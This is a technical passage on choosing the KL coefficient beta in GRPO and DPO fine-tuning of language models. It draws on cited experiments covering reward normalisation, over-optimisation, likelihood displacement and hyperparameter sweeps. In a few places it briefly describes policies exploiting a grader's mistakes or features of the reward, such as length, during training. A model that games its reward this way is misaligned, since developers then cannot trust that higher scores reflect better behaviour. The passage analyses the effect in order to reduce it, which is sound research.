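GRPO's loss weighs (*r* − mean)/*s* against β times the divergence, where *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying both terms by *s* changes the size of the update but not the balance between them:

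$$\frac{r - \text{mean}}{s} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \quad\longrightarrow\quad (r - \text{mean}) - (\beta s)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

On the scale of the raw reward, the coefficient is therefore β*s*. When a fraction *p* of the responses is correct and rewards are 0 or 1, *s* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For a group of 16 responses and β = 0.04, this gives:

| Correct responses | *s* | β on the raw reward | Advantage of a correct response |
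|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.017 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.010 | 3.87 |
| 0 | 0 | Penalty only | None |

The values of *s* are the same for 15 correct responses as for one, so the penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. The last row is an exception because when all the responses fail, or all succeed, the advantages are zero and only the penalty is left, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. If all the responses to a prompt would otherwise fail, a single lucky correct answer can therefore take the penalty from being the only influence on the update to being at its weakest.

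*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) instead describes the division as a way of making prompts equally learnable. It calculates the forward KL between the starting policy and the optimum, which is about *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²) nats with raw rewards and about 1/(2β²) after the division, whatever the success rate. Both formulas are approximations for large β, and at the coefficients people use, the division does not equalize this KL across prompts. At β = 0.04 the second formula gives 312 nats, but the exact value is 24 nats for a prompt solved half the time and 94 for one solved once in 16 attempts.

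### Removing the division

Without division by the group's standard deviation, β sets the penalty relative to the raw reward, so the penalty has the same strength on every prompt. Removing the division while keeping the old β therefore tightens the penalty, by a factor of two on half-solved prompts and about four on prompts with one success in 16. The scale of the reward then matters too. DAPO's rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0 with the division, but twice the advantages without it, which halves the relative strength of any penalty.

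Removing the division by the standard deviation also shifts weight between prompts. In a group of 16, the absolute advantages sum to 16 for a half-solved prompt and 7.7 for a prompt with one success. Without the division, the sums are 8 and 1.9, so the half-solved prompt goes from about twice the weight of the hard one to about four times. *Olmo 3* treats the extra weight that the division gives very easy and very hard questions as a bias, so it removes the division. Someone who wants the policy to learn from rare successes might prefer to keep it.

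Forecasting gives a clearer reason to stop dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that this division can encourage overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, the policy forecasts either 0.90 or 0.99, and the reward is minus the squared error. When the event happens, 0.99 scores better by 0.0099. When it doesn't, 0.90 scores better by 0.17. Over ten questions, 0.99 gains about 0.09 in total on the nine where the event happens and loses 0.17 on the other, so the calibrated forecast of 0.90 scores better overall. After the division, every question counts equally, so the nine questions that favor 0.99 outweigh the one that favors 0.90.

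On other tasks the difference may be small. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) replaces each question's standard deviation with one running estimate for all questions, so that questions on which the model is further from its target get larger advantages. In its tests on a vision model, results with this scale differed from those with GRPO's usual scale by no more than the variation between random seeds. The choice can matter more with several reward terms. In the tool-calling experiments of Liu and colleagues, GRPO without the division never learned the output format, and its average accuracy was slightly lower than with the division, at 29.3% against 30.2%.

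### Results without a penalty

In one of the more detailed sweeps near zero, *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three KL coefficients and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Test, accuracy on a single attempt | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
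| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

Accuracy falls with each increase in the KL coefficient in every row, and the average drop between 0 and 0.001 is 1.3 points. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts hardly changes, averaging 77.4% without the penalty and 77.0% at 0.001.

The result doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, because AGPO computes advantages differently. It divides by √(*s*² + 4) and then subtracts 1 from every wrong response. In a half-solved group with rewards of 1 and −1, a correct response gets 0.45 and a wrong one −1.45, where GRPO would give 1 and −1. Xu and colleagues argue that training dominated by such negative updates depends less on a KL penalty than GRPO or PPO does, since it mostly removes wrong answers and leaves the policy's other behavior unchanged. They also saw accuracy decline noticeably when training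 without the penalty went on for hundreds of steps, so their sweep supports β = 0 for runs that stop before that decline.

In *iGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to improve on its own earlier drafts, the best KL coefficient was 0.0001, which scored 70.23% against 69.31% for 0.001. The differences were small, so the researchers chose zero to simplify training and reduce overhead. The KL penalty requires a frozen copy of the starting model, which takes 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, and an extra pass through it for every response. Removing the penalty saves less memory with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, because switching those matrices off recovers the starting model without a second copy.

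Removing the KL penalty can weaken general abilities that tests on the training task don't measure. *APO* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the penalty on models that reason about images. The model without it learned faster and did better on reasoning at most training steps, but the model with it consistently scored higher on general benchmarks. The penalty can't be relied on to preserve general abilities, however, because InstructGPT's developers found that even a very large β did not restore lost ones. A developer who drops the penalty should still test the model on tasks outside the training set to check whether training weakened other abilities.

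### Runs that needed a penalty

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly from pretraining, with β = 0.0001 and k3 in the loss. The paper tested the penalty on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, where the reward rose steadily with the penalty but eventually crashed without it.

The crash involved the two programs that large training runs use, one to generate responses quickly and the other to compute gradients. Given identical weights, the two should assign identical probabilities, but they round numbers differently, and the small discrepancies distort the ratio between current and rollout probabilities. In the run without a penalty, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities kept growing. Entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, also collapsed.

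This setup was unusually fragile. A pretrained model rarely writes out its reasoning, so Tang and colleagues chose an update rule that keeps a gradient on every token and quickly amplifies rare ones. In their comparison, the model learned faster with this rule than with DAPO or GRPO, but training was also the least stable. Stability also depended on the probability ratio. Training collapsed within about 800 steps with the standard ratio, but remained stable when the ratio was calculated using the probabilities from the program that computes gradients.

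The same project later trained without a KL penalty. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the shortest correct solutions the trained policy had produced, which shrank the gap between the two programs. They then resumed reinforcement learning with β = 0 because they thought a penalty would needlessly restrict a model that already reasoned well. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 88.1% to 92.5%. Removing the penalty did no visible harm, but the gain can't be attributed to that alone because they had also changed how the loss weighs long responses.

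A decaying coefficient combines both stages in one run. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions by writing database queries, running them and correcting them. It set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. On a small Gemma 4 model, this schedule scored 2.09 points higher than β = 0 throughout. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. Without the penalty, most of the drop came in the first 40 steps, and accuracy then stalled.

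The gap is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. Each score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so a difference of this size between two runs is suggestive but not conclusive. Kakkar and colleagues also didn't try a constant small β, so the experiment favours a penalty early in training but doesn't show that it has to decay. They used the same schedule for their main 31-billion-parameter model, whose entropy was already low at the start (0.17), so a penalty had less to preserve.

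A weak KL penalty seems riskier for models that start from careful fine-tuning. *In-Context VLA* (2026) trained a robot-control model with GRPO and found that accuracy was fairly flat for β between 0.005 and 0.02 and fell outside that range. With a lower β, the policy drifted away from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and with a higher β it couldn't learn better timing for its tool calls. In *Where to Look* (2026), where a model explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint, the fine-tuned model succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO reduced this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01, so the stronger penalty limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

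*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed at β = 0 when the reward came only at the end of a task. The models were trained from scratch with no reference model, and the KL penalty measured distance from the rollout policy. The result is therefore evidence for limiting the size of each update, not for keeping the policy close to a reference model.

### Too weak or too strong

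Even with a KL penalty, test accuracy can fall late in a long run. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about step 140. After that, reward on the training problems kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. The same answer checker was used for both, so the policy had learned habits that earned reward on problems it had seen but didn't carry over to new ones. This is closer to overfitting than to exploiting a faulty reward.

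They then restarted training from the peak checkpoint with four KL coefficients, using that checkpoint as the reference model. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Measuring the penalty from the original pretrained model instead led to rapid deterioration.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. Reverse KL only weakly penalizes a policy that abandons most of the reference model's solutions. If the reference model has ten equally likely ways to solve a problem and the policy keeps one, the reverse KL is log 10, or 2.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.0023 at β = 0.001. The forward KL would be very large, because the policy almost never produces the other nine.

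That explanation fits only half of their evidence. Their main runs put k3 in the loss, where its gradient at each token is that of the forward KL. They repeated the experiment with k2, whose gradient at each token is that of the reverse KL, and got the same pattern. Since both penalties failed in the same way, the direction of the KL is unlikely to be the whole cause. Both are also computed on text the policy generated, so neither measures what happens on solution paths the policy no longer samples.

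To close this gap, Huang and colleagues add one correct response from the reference model to every group, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise lose. They also train a blend of the policy and the reference model instead of the policy alone. Over 200 further steps, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8%, and on Qwen3-8B it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The added responses were enough to prevent the collapse, and the blend raised peak accuracy. They chose checkpoints by AIME 2024 score, which biases the result on that test upward, but scores on the other two tests also improved.

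### Which correct answers survive

Dymetman's analysis explains what a KL penalty can do when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, so the objective does not distinguish a policy that repeats a single correct answer from one that uses all of them.

Any positive β breaks the tie among policies that are always correct. At the reward-tilted optimum, the odds of each correct answer against any wrong one rise by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the correct answers keep their relative frequencies. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In one of his examples, the reference model gives five possible answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are correct. The filtered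 model gives those three 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats, the smallest of any policy that is always correct.

A real network may be unable to reach the filtered model, and a small β then becomes risky. Take the same five answers and suppose training can reach only two policies. The first always gives the first answer, so its accuracy is 100% and its divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The second keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but is wrong 1% of the time, with a divergence of 0.64 nats. The objective favours the second only if

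$$0.99 - 0.64\,\beta > 1 - 2.30\,\beta, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad \beta > 0.006$$

At β = 0.04 the varied policy scores higher, but at 0.001 the repetitive one does, because one percentage point of accuracy then outweighs all the lost variety. GRPO's division by *s* favors the repetitive policy further. On a prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time, *s* is 0.10, so a coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.004, and the repetitive policy scores higher even at that setting.

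Dymetman tested the idea on a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy could see only the previous symbol, so it could not represent the filtered model exactly. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Other policies with the same restriction stayed much closer to the filtered model, but the one that matched it best by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time. In this example, high accuracy largely required losing variety. Language models are far more flexible, but that may not be enough to prevent collapse. When Dymetman let the policy see both earlier symbols, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed.

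The analysis also gives a way to choose β from a target accuracy μ, if *A* is the reference model's accuracy:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\dfrac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\dfrac{1-A}{A}}$$

To reach 90% accuracy, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite and no training is needed. These values are for raw rewards and are far above any in the recipes. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy for a reference model with 10% accuracy is wrong less than once in a billion attempts. Lowering β to 0.0001 therefore makes practically no difference to the optimal accuracy. The larger value more strongly penalizes changes to the policy that don't improve accuracy, including the loss of alternative solutions.

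A policy can in principle become accurate without diverging far from the reference model, which weakens *DAPO*'s case for removing the KL penalty. If the reference model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, perfect accuracy requires a divergence of only log 16, or 2.8 nats per response. Even a success rate of one in a million requires only 13.8 nats. A run averaging 0.05 nats per token diverges by 200 nats over a 4,000-token response, and in principle nearly all of that is unnecessary. But gradient descent may not find a low-divergence solution, and a penalty that prevents larger divergence could also prevent learning. The results at β = 1 in *ARMOR* look like an example of this.

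### Different strengths for different domains

DeepSeek no longer uses the same KL penalty strength for every domain. When it trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, tool use and general assistance in one stage of reinforcement learning, it found that different domains benefited from different strengths. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. The rewards also differ by domain, since rules check the reasoning and tool-use tasks while a language model grades general requests against written criteria. The penalty is more useful where the model being trained can exploit the grader's mistakes.

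DeepSeek-V3.2 also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a domain's KL coefficient β sets the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence on every prompt in that domain. Coefficients are comparable across domains only if the reward scales match. A domain graded from 0 to 10 needs ten times the β of one graded from 0 to 1 to restrain the policy equally.

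### Choosing zero, a small value or a decaying one

A KL coefficient of **zero** suits a run with a reliable answer checker, a starting model that already reasons well, and regular tests on new problems to determine when to stop. The generating and training programs should also assign nearly the same probabilities to the same tokens. If the gap between their probabilities starts to widen, the first step is to correct the probability ratio. A coefficient of about 0.0001 is a second safeguard that is easy to add.

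**A small constant value** is the better default when a learned model or a judge supplies the reward, when the starting checkpoint has specialised skills that the reward doesn't measure, or when the model has to stay good at other tasks. Reasonable starting points are 0.0001 to 0.001 for long reasoning and 0.005 to 0.02 for short responses from a fine-tuned model. These ranges assume that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, multiplying the ranges by the typical standard deviation, usually 0.2 to 0.5 for right-or-wrong tasks, restrains the model about as much.

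**A decaying value** makes sense when entropy drops sharply in the first few dozen steps and the reward is reliable enough to do without a penalty later. A parallel run with a constant value is useful because the published comparison doesn't settle whether the decay helps. If accuracy on new problems has already begun to fall, the results of Huang and colleagues suggest going back to the best checkpoint, because raising β at that point mostly just delays the decline.

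## Setting beta in DPO

In DPO, β scales the preference margin Δ inside the loss on each comparison, −log σ(βΔ). It does not multiply a measured divergence, because DPO never samples from the policy during training. At the exact optimum, this β equals the KL coefficient in the shared objective. In practice, how far the policy moves also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser, the number of steps and the comparisons in the dataset.

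### From ideal margins to a finite dataset

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share *p* of them prefer the first. DPO's loss is then lowest at the margin

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 99% of annotators prefer the first response, the ideal margin is 46 nats at β = 0.1 and 9.2 nats at β = 0.5.

Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so the observed share is 100% and the ideal margin is infinite at every β. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the margin up. PPO has some protection because its reward model gives finite scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO loses this source of regularisation and can produce a policy that always gives the same response.

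Responses outside the dataset don't enter the DPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible responses and two comparisons that rank the first two in opposite orders. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two stay equally likely. A policy that gives the third response 98% probability and the others 1% each has the same loss as the reference model, despite a KL divergence of 0.99 nats from it.

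A DPO β is also not interchangeable with a PPO β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β in the loss is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. The comparisons alone aren't enough to separate the coefficient from the noise scale, so a β of 0.1 could mean a coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a coefficient of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2.

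### Why a smaller β can move the policy less

Developers usually lower β to let the policy move further. But β also multiplies the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the gradient is −β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, so halving β halves the first update.

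Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance τ. Once the gradient for a pair is smaller than τ, noise, the decaying learning rate or the end of the run prevents further progress. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

With a gradient tolerance of τ = 0.0006, the margin stops growing at about 424 nats when β is 0.002, 275 when it is 0.01 and 51 when it is 0.1. The formula gives the largest margin at β ≈ 4.6τ, or about 0.0028. When β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the tolerance from the first step, so the policy should hardly move.

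To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SGD on about 36,000 human comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, keeping the learning rate fixed. The KL figures come from responses sampled from the trained policies.

| β | Margin from the formula (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | Measured KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | No movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | No movement | 28 | 0.35 |
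| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The divergence rises and then falls, as the formula predicts. The measured margins are much smaller than predicted because the formula gives a ceiling for a single pair, while the measured means average over many pairs at different stages. The lower limit is also less strict than the formula implies, since the policy moved substantially at β = 0.001. Kruzhilov estimated τ from this same sweep, so the agreement in shape is a consistency check, not an independent prediction.

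These divergences are large. At 0.54 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a total divergence of 216 nats. Even at β = 0.04, the total is 52 nats.

The optimiser determines whether this matters at ordinary values of β. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If *m* and *v* are the running averages of the gradient and its square, with β factored out of both, the update is

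$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. When β is large enough for ε/β to be negligible, β cancels from the size of the update. It then affects only how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows, so a smaller β does allow more movement. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation was half lost at a β of about 10⁻⁵ in one setup and 7 × 10⁻⁷ in another, both at the start of training. Developers who use Adam with β between 0.01 and 0.2 are far above those values. The learning rate still matters under Adam, because it sets how far the policy gets before training ends.

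### Equal losses can hide different policies

Since the loss depends only on the product βΔ, a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 gives the same loss, 0.313, as a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov obtained matching losses in training runs on UltraFeedback by doubling β and halving the learning rate. The table shows averages over four random seeds, with length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

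| β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL per token (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4% |

Validation loss would give a developer no reason to prefer the second run, although it was 14 points better and had moved about a third as far. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of ten. Such closely matched losses are common but not guaranteed, and on a noisier dataset they matched less closely.

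Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it starts at zero:

$$L = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

This loss has the same minimum as DPO's, but its gradient is −σ(−βΔ), without the extra factor of β. With this gradient, a smaller β always allows a larger margin under SGD. The change makes tuning easier but does not improve the method itself. In eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, there was no significant difference in quality.

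### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The worse of the two UltraFeedback runs had moved further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had found the same pattern in a broader experiment. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

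For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. With a low β, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Repeated comparisons can't explain such an early decline, because the policy had not yet trained on any of them twice. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference policy and over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was more resistant to over-optimisation.

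Gao and colleagues fitted the curve *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* = √KL, to gold reward in reinforcement learning. The same curve also described these results well when win rate replaced gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish its exact formula.

DPO tends to amplify any preference for length in its data, so longer summaries were a possible explanation for the drop in win rate at high divergence. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still fell at high divergence, and at low divergence it was lower than without the correction. The policy was therefore exploiting other features as well as length.

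Two of the usual training statistics, the loss and the share of comparisons that the implicit reward ranked correctly, had no clear relation to the win rate among models of the same size.

### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

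For example, suppose a model scores one-word answers only by how negative they are, and training teaches it to prefer "No" to "Never". The quickest way to separate the two is to make the model less negative in general. One such step lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| Answer | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
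| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The margin has grown by 1 nat, as the loss requires, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers, and repeated the experiment with ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as "yes".

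The effect was more serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe prompt and trained the model to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

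Their theory links the problem to similar internal representations. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Computing the score takes one pass through the data before training. On UltraFeedback, groups of pairs with higher scores lost more probability, while the edit distance between the two responses predicted almost none of the loss. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

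*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. They prove that DPO's loss also follows from an objective that penalizes only the responses in the dataset. The penalty for each response is proportional to *t* log *t*, where *t* is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This function is lowest at *t* = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at *t* = 1, where the two models match. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as every response in it, the optimum of this objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability.

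In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some preferred responses lost probability in the first pass through the data, and 99.63% of those lost more in each of the next three passes.

Some decline in the probability of preferred responses is normal. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as this probability fell, and worsened only after it had fallen a lot. Their reference models had already learned to imitate the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from the reference made those responses less likely. Displacement is harmful when the probability moves to worse responses, which a developer can detect only by sampling from the policy.

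### Changing the loss

**Limiting the margin.** Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats, and overshooting it raises the loss. IPO's underlying objective is the probability of beating a comparison response, minus the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this probability is bounded, whereas DPO's implicit reward can grow until it dominates the KL term. If 99% of annotators prefer one response, the ideal margin at β = 0.1 is 4.9 nats for IPO and 46 for DPO.

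Rafailov and colleagues found that, at the same β, IPO moved less from the reference model than DPO and over-optimised less, with little or no decline in the largest model. This may partly be because β means something different in IPO. Their version of the loss, (βΔ − 1)², also has a target of 1/β, twice the usual one, so it helps to check which version a library uses. The learning rate needs retuning too, because the usual formula's initial gradient with respect to Δ is −1/β, which is 200 times DPO's at β = 0.1.

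A fixed target margin can be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss with a pair still in the wrong order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 20 nats, a target margin of 5 nats leaves that response 15 nats ahead. IPO also controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, and doesn't keep either probability near its reference value. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement under IPO too.

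*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL is too weak a penalty when the policy can't collect new data. If a response becomes 64 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the ratio *t* is 64, but log *t* is only 4.2. The paper's method, χPO, adds a chi-squared divergence, which grows with *t* itself. This replaces log *t* with *t* + log *t* in DPO's loss.

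In the three-response example from the first section, with β = 0.25, the probability of the confident wrong answer C rose from 0.01 to 0.643 under the KL penalty alone. With the combined penalty, the optimum gives C a probability of only 0.056 and the correct answer B 0.700. The mean gold reward is 0.64, compared with −0.30 for the KL penalty alone at the same β and 0.50 at its best β. As before, the combined penalty works because the reference model rarely produced C.

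Huang and colleagues prove that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, χPO can compete with any policy that the reference model covers well, even if the reference model covers other policies badly. The new term adds little when a response's probability falls, so χPO resists displacement only slightly better than DPO. By Pipano and colleagues' argument, the limit is 57% of the reference probability for χPO and 37% for DPO.

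SquaredPO uses the penalty function (log *t*)²/2, where *t* is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The penalty is lowest at *t* = 1. The loss divides each response's β by its *t*, so the coefficient doubles for a preferred response that falls to half its reference probability. The table shows win rates against the starting model on summaries.

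| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO was the most stable, but no method improved much on the starting model. All three methods used settings typical of DPO, with β = 0.01, so the comparison doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well with a larger β or less training.

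**Adding a likelihood term.** Another option is to add −α log π(*y*⁺) to the loss, which rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely. In the "No" and "Never" example at β = 0.1, the step lowers DPO's loss by 0.049 but raises −log π(*y*⁺) by 0.37, so it increases the total loss for any α above 0.13. In the safety experiment of Razin and colleagues, a term of this kind prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering out pairs with similar responses raised refusals more. Huang and colleagues prove that a related term, averaged over the reference model's responses, can guarantee protection from over-optimisation only under assumptions that language models don't meet.

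### Changing β or the data during training

The best β depends on the comparisons. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia-1.4B on pairs of similar quality and found that raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's outputs, which made the pairs easy to tell apart, a larger β helped. Their method adjusts β for each batch:

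$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]$$

Here *M̄* is the batch's average gap in implicit reward, *M*₀ is the running average of that gap, and α sets how strongly β responds to the difference between them. With β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a batch gap 1 above the running average, β rises to 0.15. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small gaps. It improved results on all the Pythia models tested.

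Wu and colleagues raise β on easy batches to make the updates more cautious. But because β multiplies the gradient, raising it strengthens the update for any pair whose βΔ is below about 1.28, and weakens it only above that. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) instead raises β temporarily on uncertain batches, to enforce stronger margins. It also adjusts β more slowly in response to a smoothed measurement of KL. Both papers report gains over a fixed β, so they don't settle which batches need the larger value. Chai's slower adjustment has the clearer rationale, because it responds to the divergence that β is supposed to control.

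Unlike these changes, fresh comparisons give the loss information about responses missing from the dataset. The current policy generates new pairs of responses, people or a judge model label them, and training continues on the results. If "Yes" has become the most likely answer in the earlier example, it will appear in the new pairs and the judge can reject it. Huang and colleagues describe such feedback as an effective but costly way to reduce over-optimisation.

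New preference pairs need to be sampled from the policy as it changes, and the two responses in each pair need to differ clearly in quality. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the starting model, but training still failed because the two responses in many pairs were nearly the same.

Developers who run repeated rounds also have to choose which reference model to use. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to separate the effect of the reference model from that of the model that supplies the responses. Developers can also treat the two separately in practice by refreshing the responses and keeping the original reference model. If they replace the reference in every round, β no longer limits the total divergence from the original model, as with R1-Zero's periodic replacements.

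### Sweeping β and the learning rate together

1. **Clean the comparisons first.** Remove pairs whose two responses are nearly equivalent, especially in safety data.
2. **Train on a grid.** Four values of β, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with three learning rates a factor of three apart make twelve runs. Use Adam, or Kruzhilov's version of the loss with SGD, so that changing β doesn't also rescale every update.
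3. **Save checkpoints early.** The best one may come within the first quarter of a pass through the data.
4. **Measure KL on the policy's own responses.** Kruzhilov samples 8 responses to each of 256 validation prompts and averages log π − log π_ref. The average log-ratio on the dataset's responses is not a substitute, because it leaves out everything the policy has learned to write instead. The estimate can be slightly negative when the policy has hardly moved.
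5. **Judge the same samples for quality**, and record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately.

Suppose four of the runs end like this:

| β | Learning rate | KL per response (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 61% |
| 0.03 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 61% |
| 0.03 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 54% |

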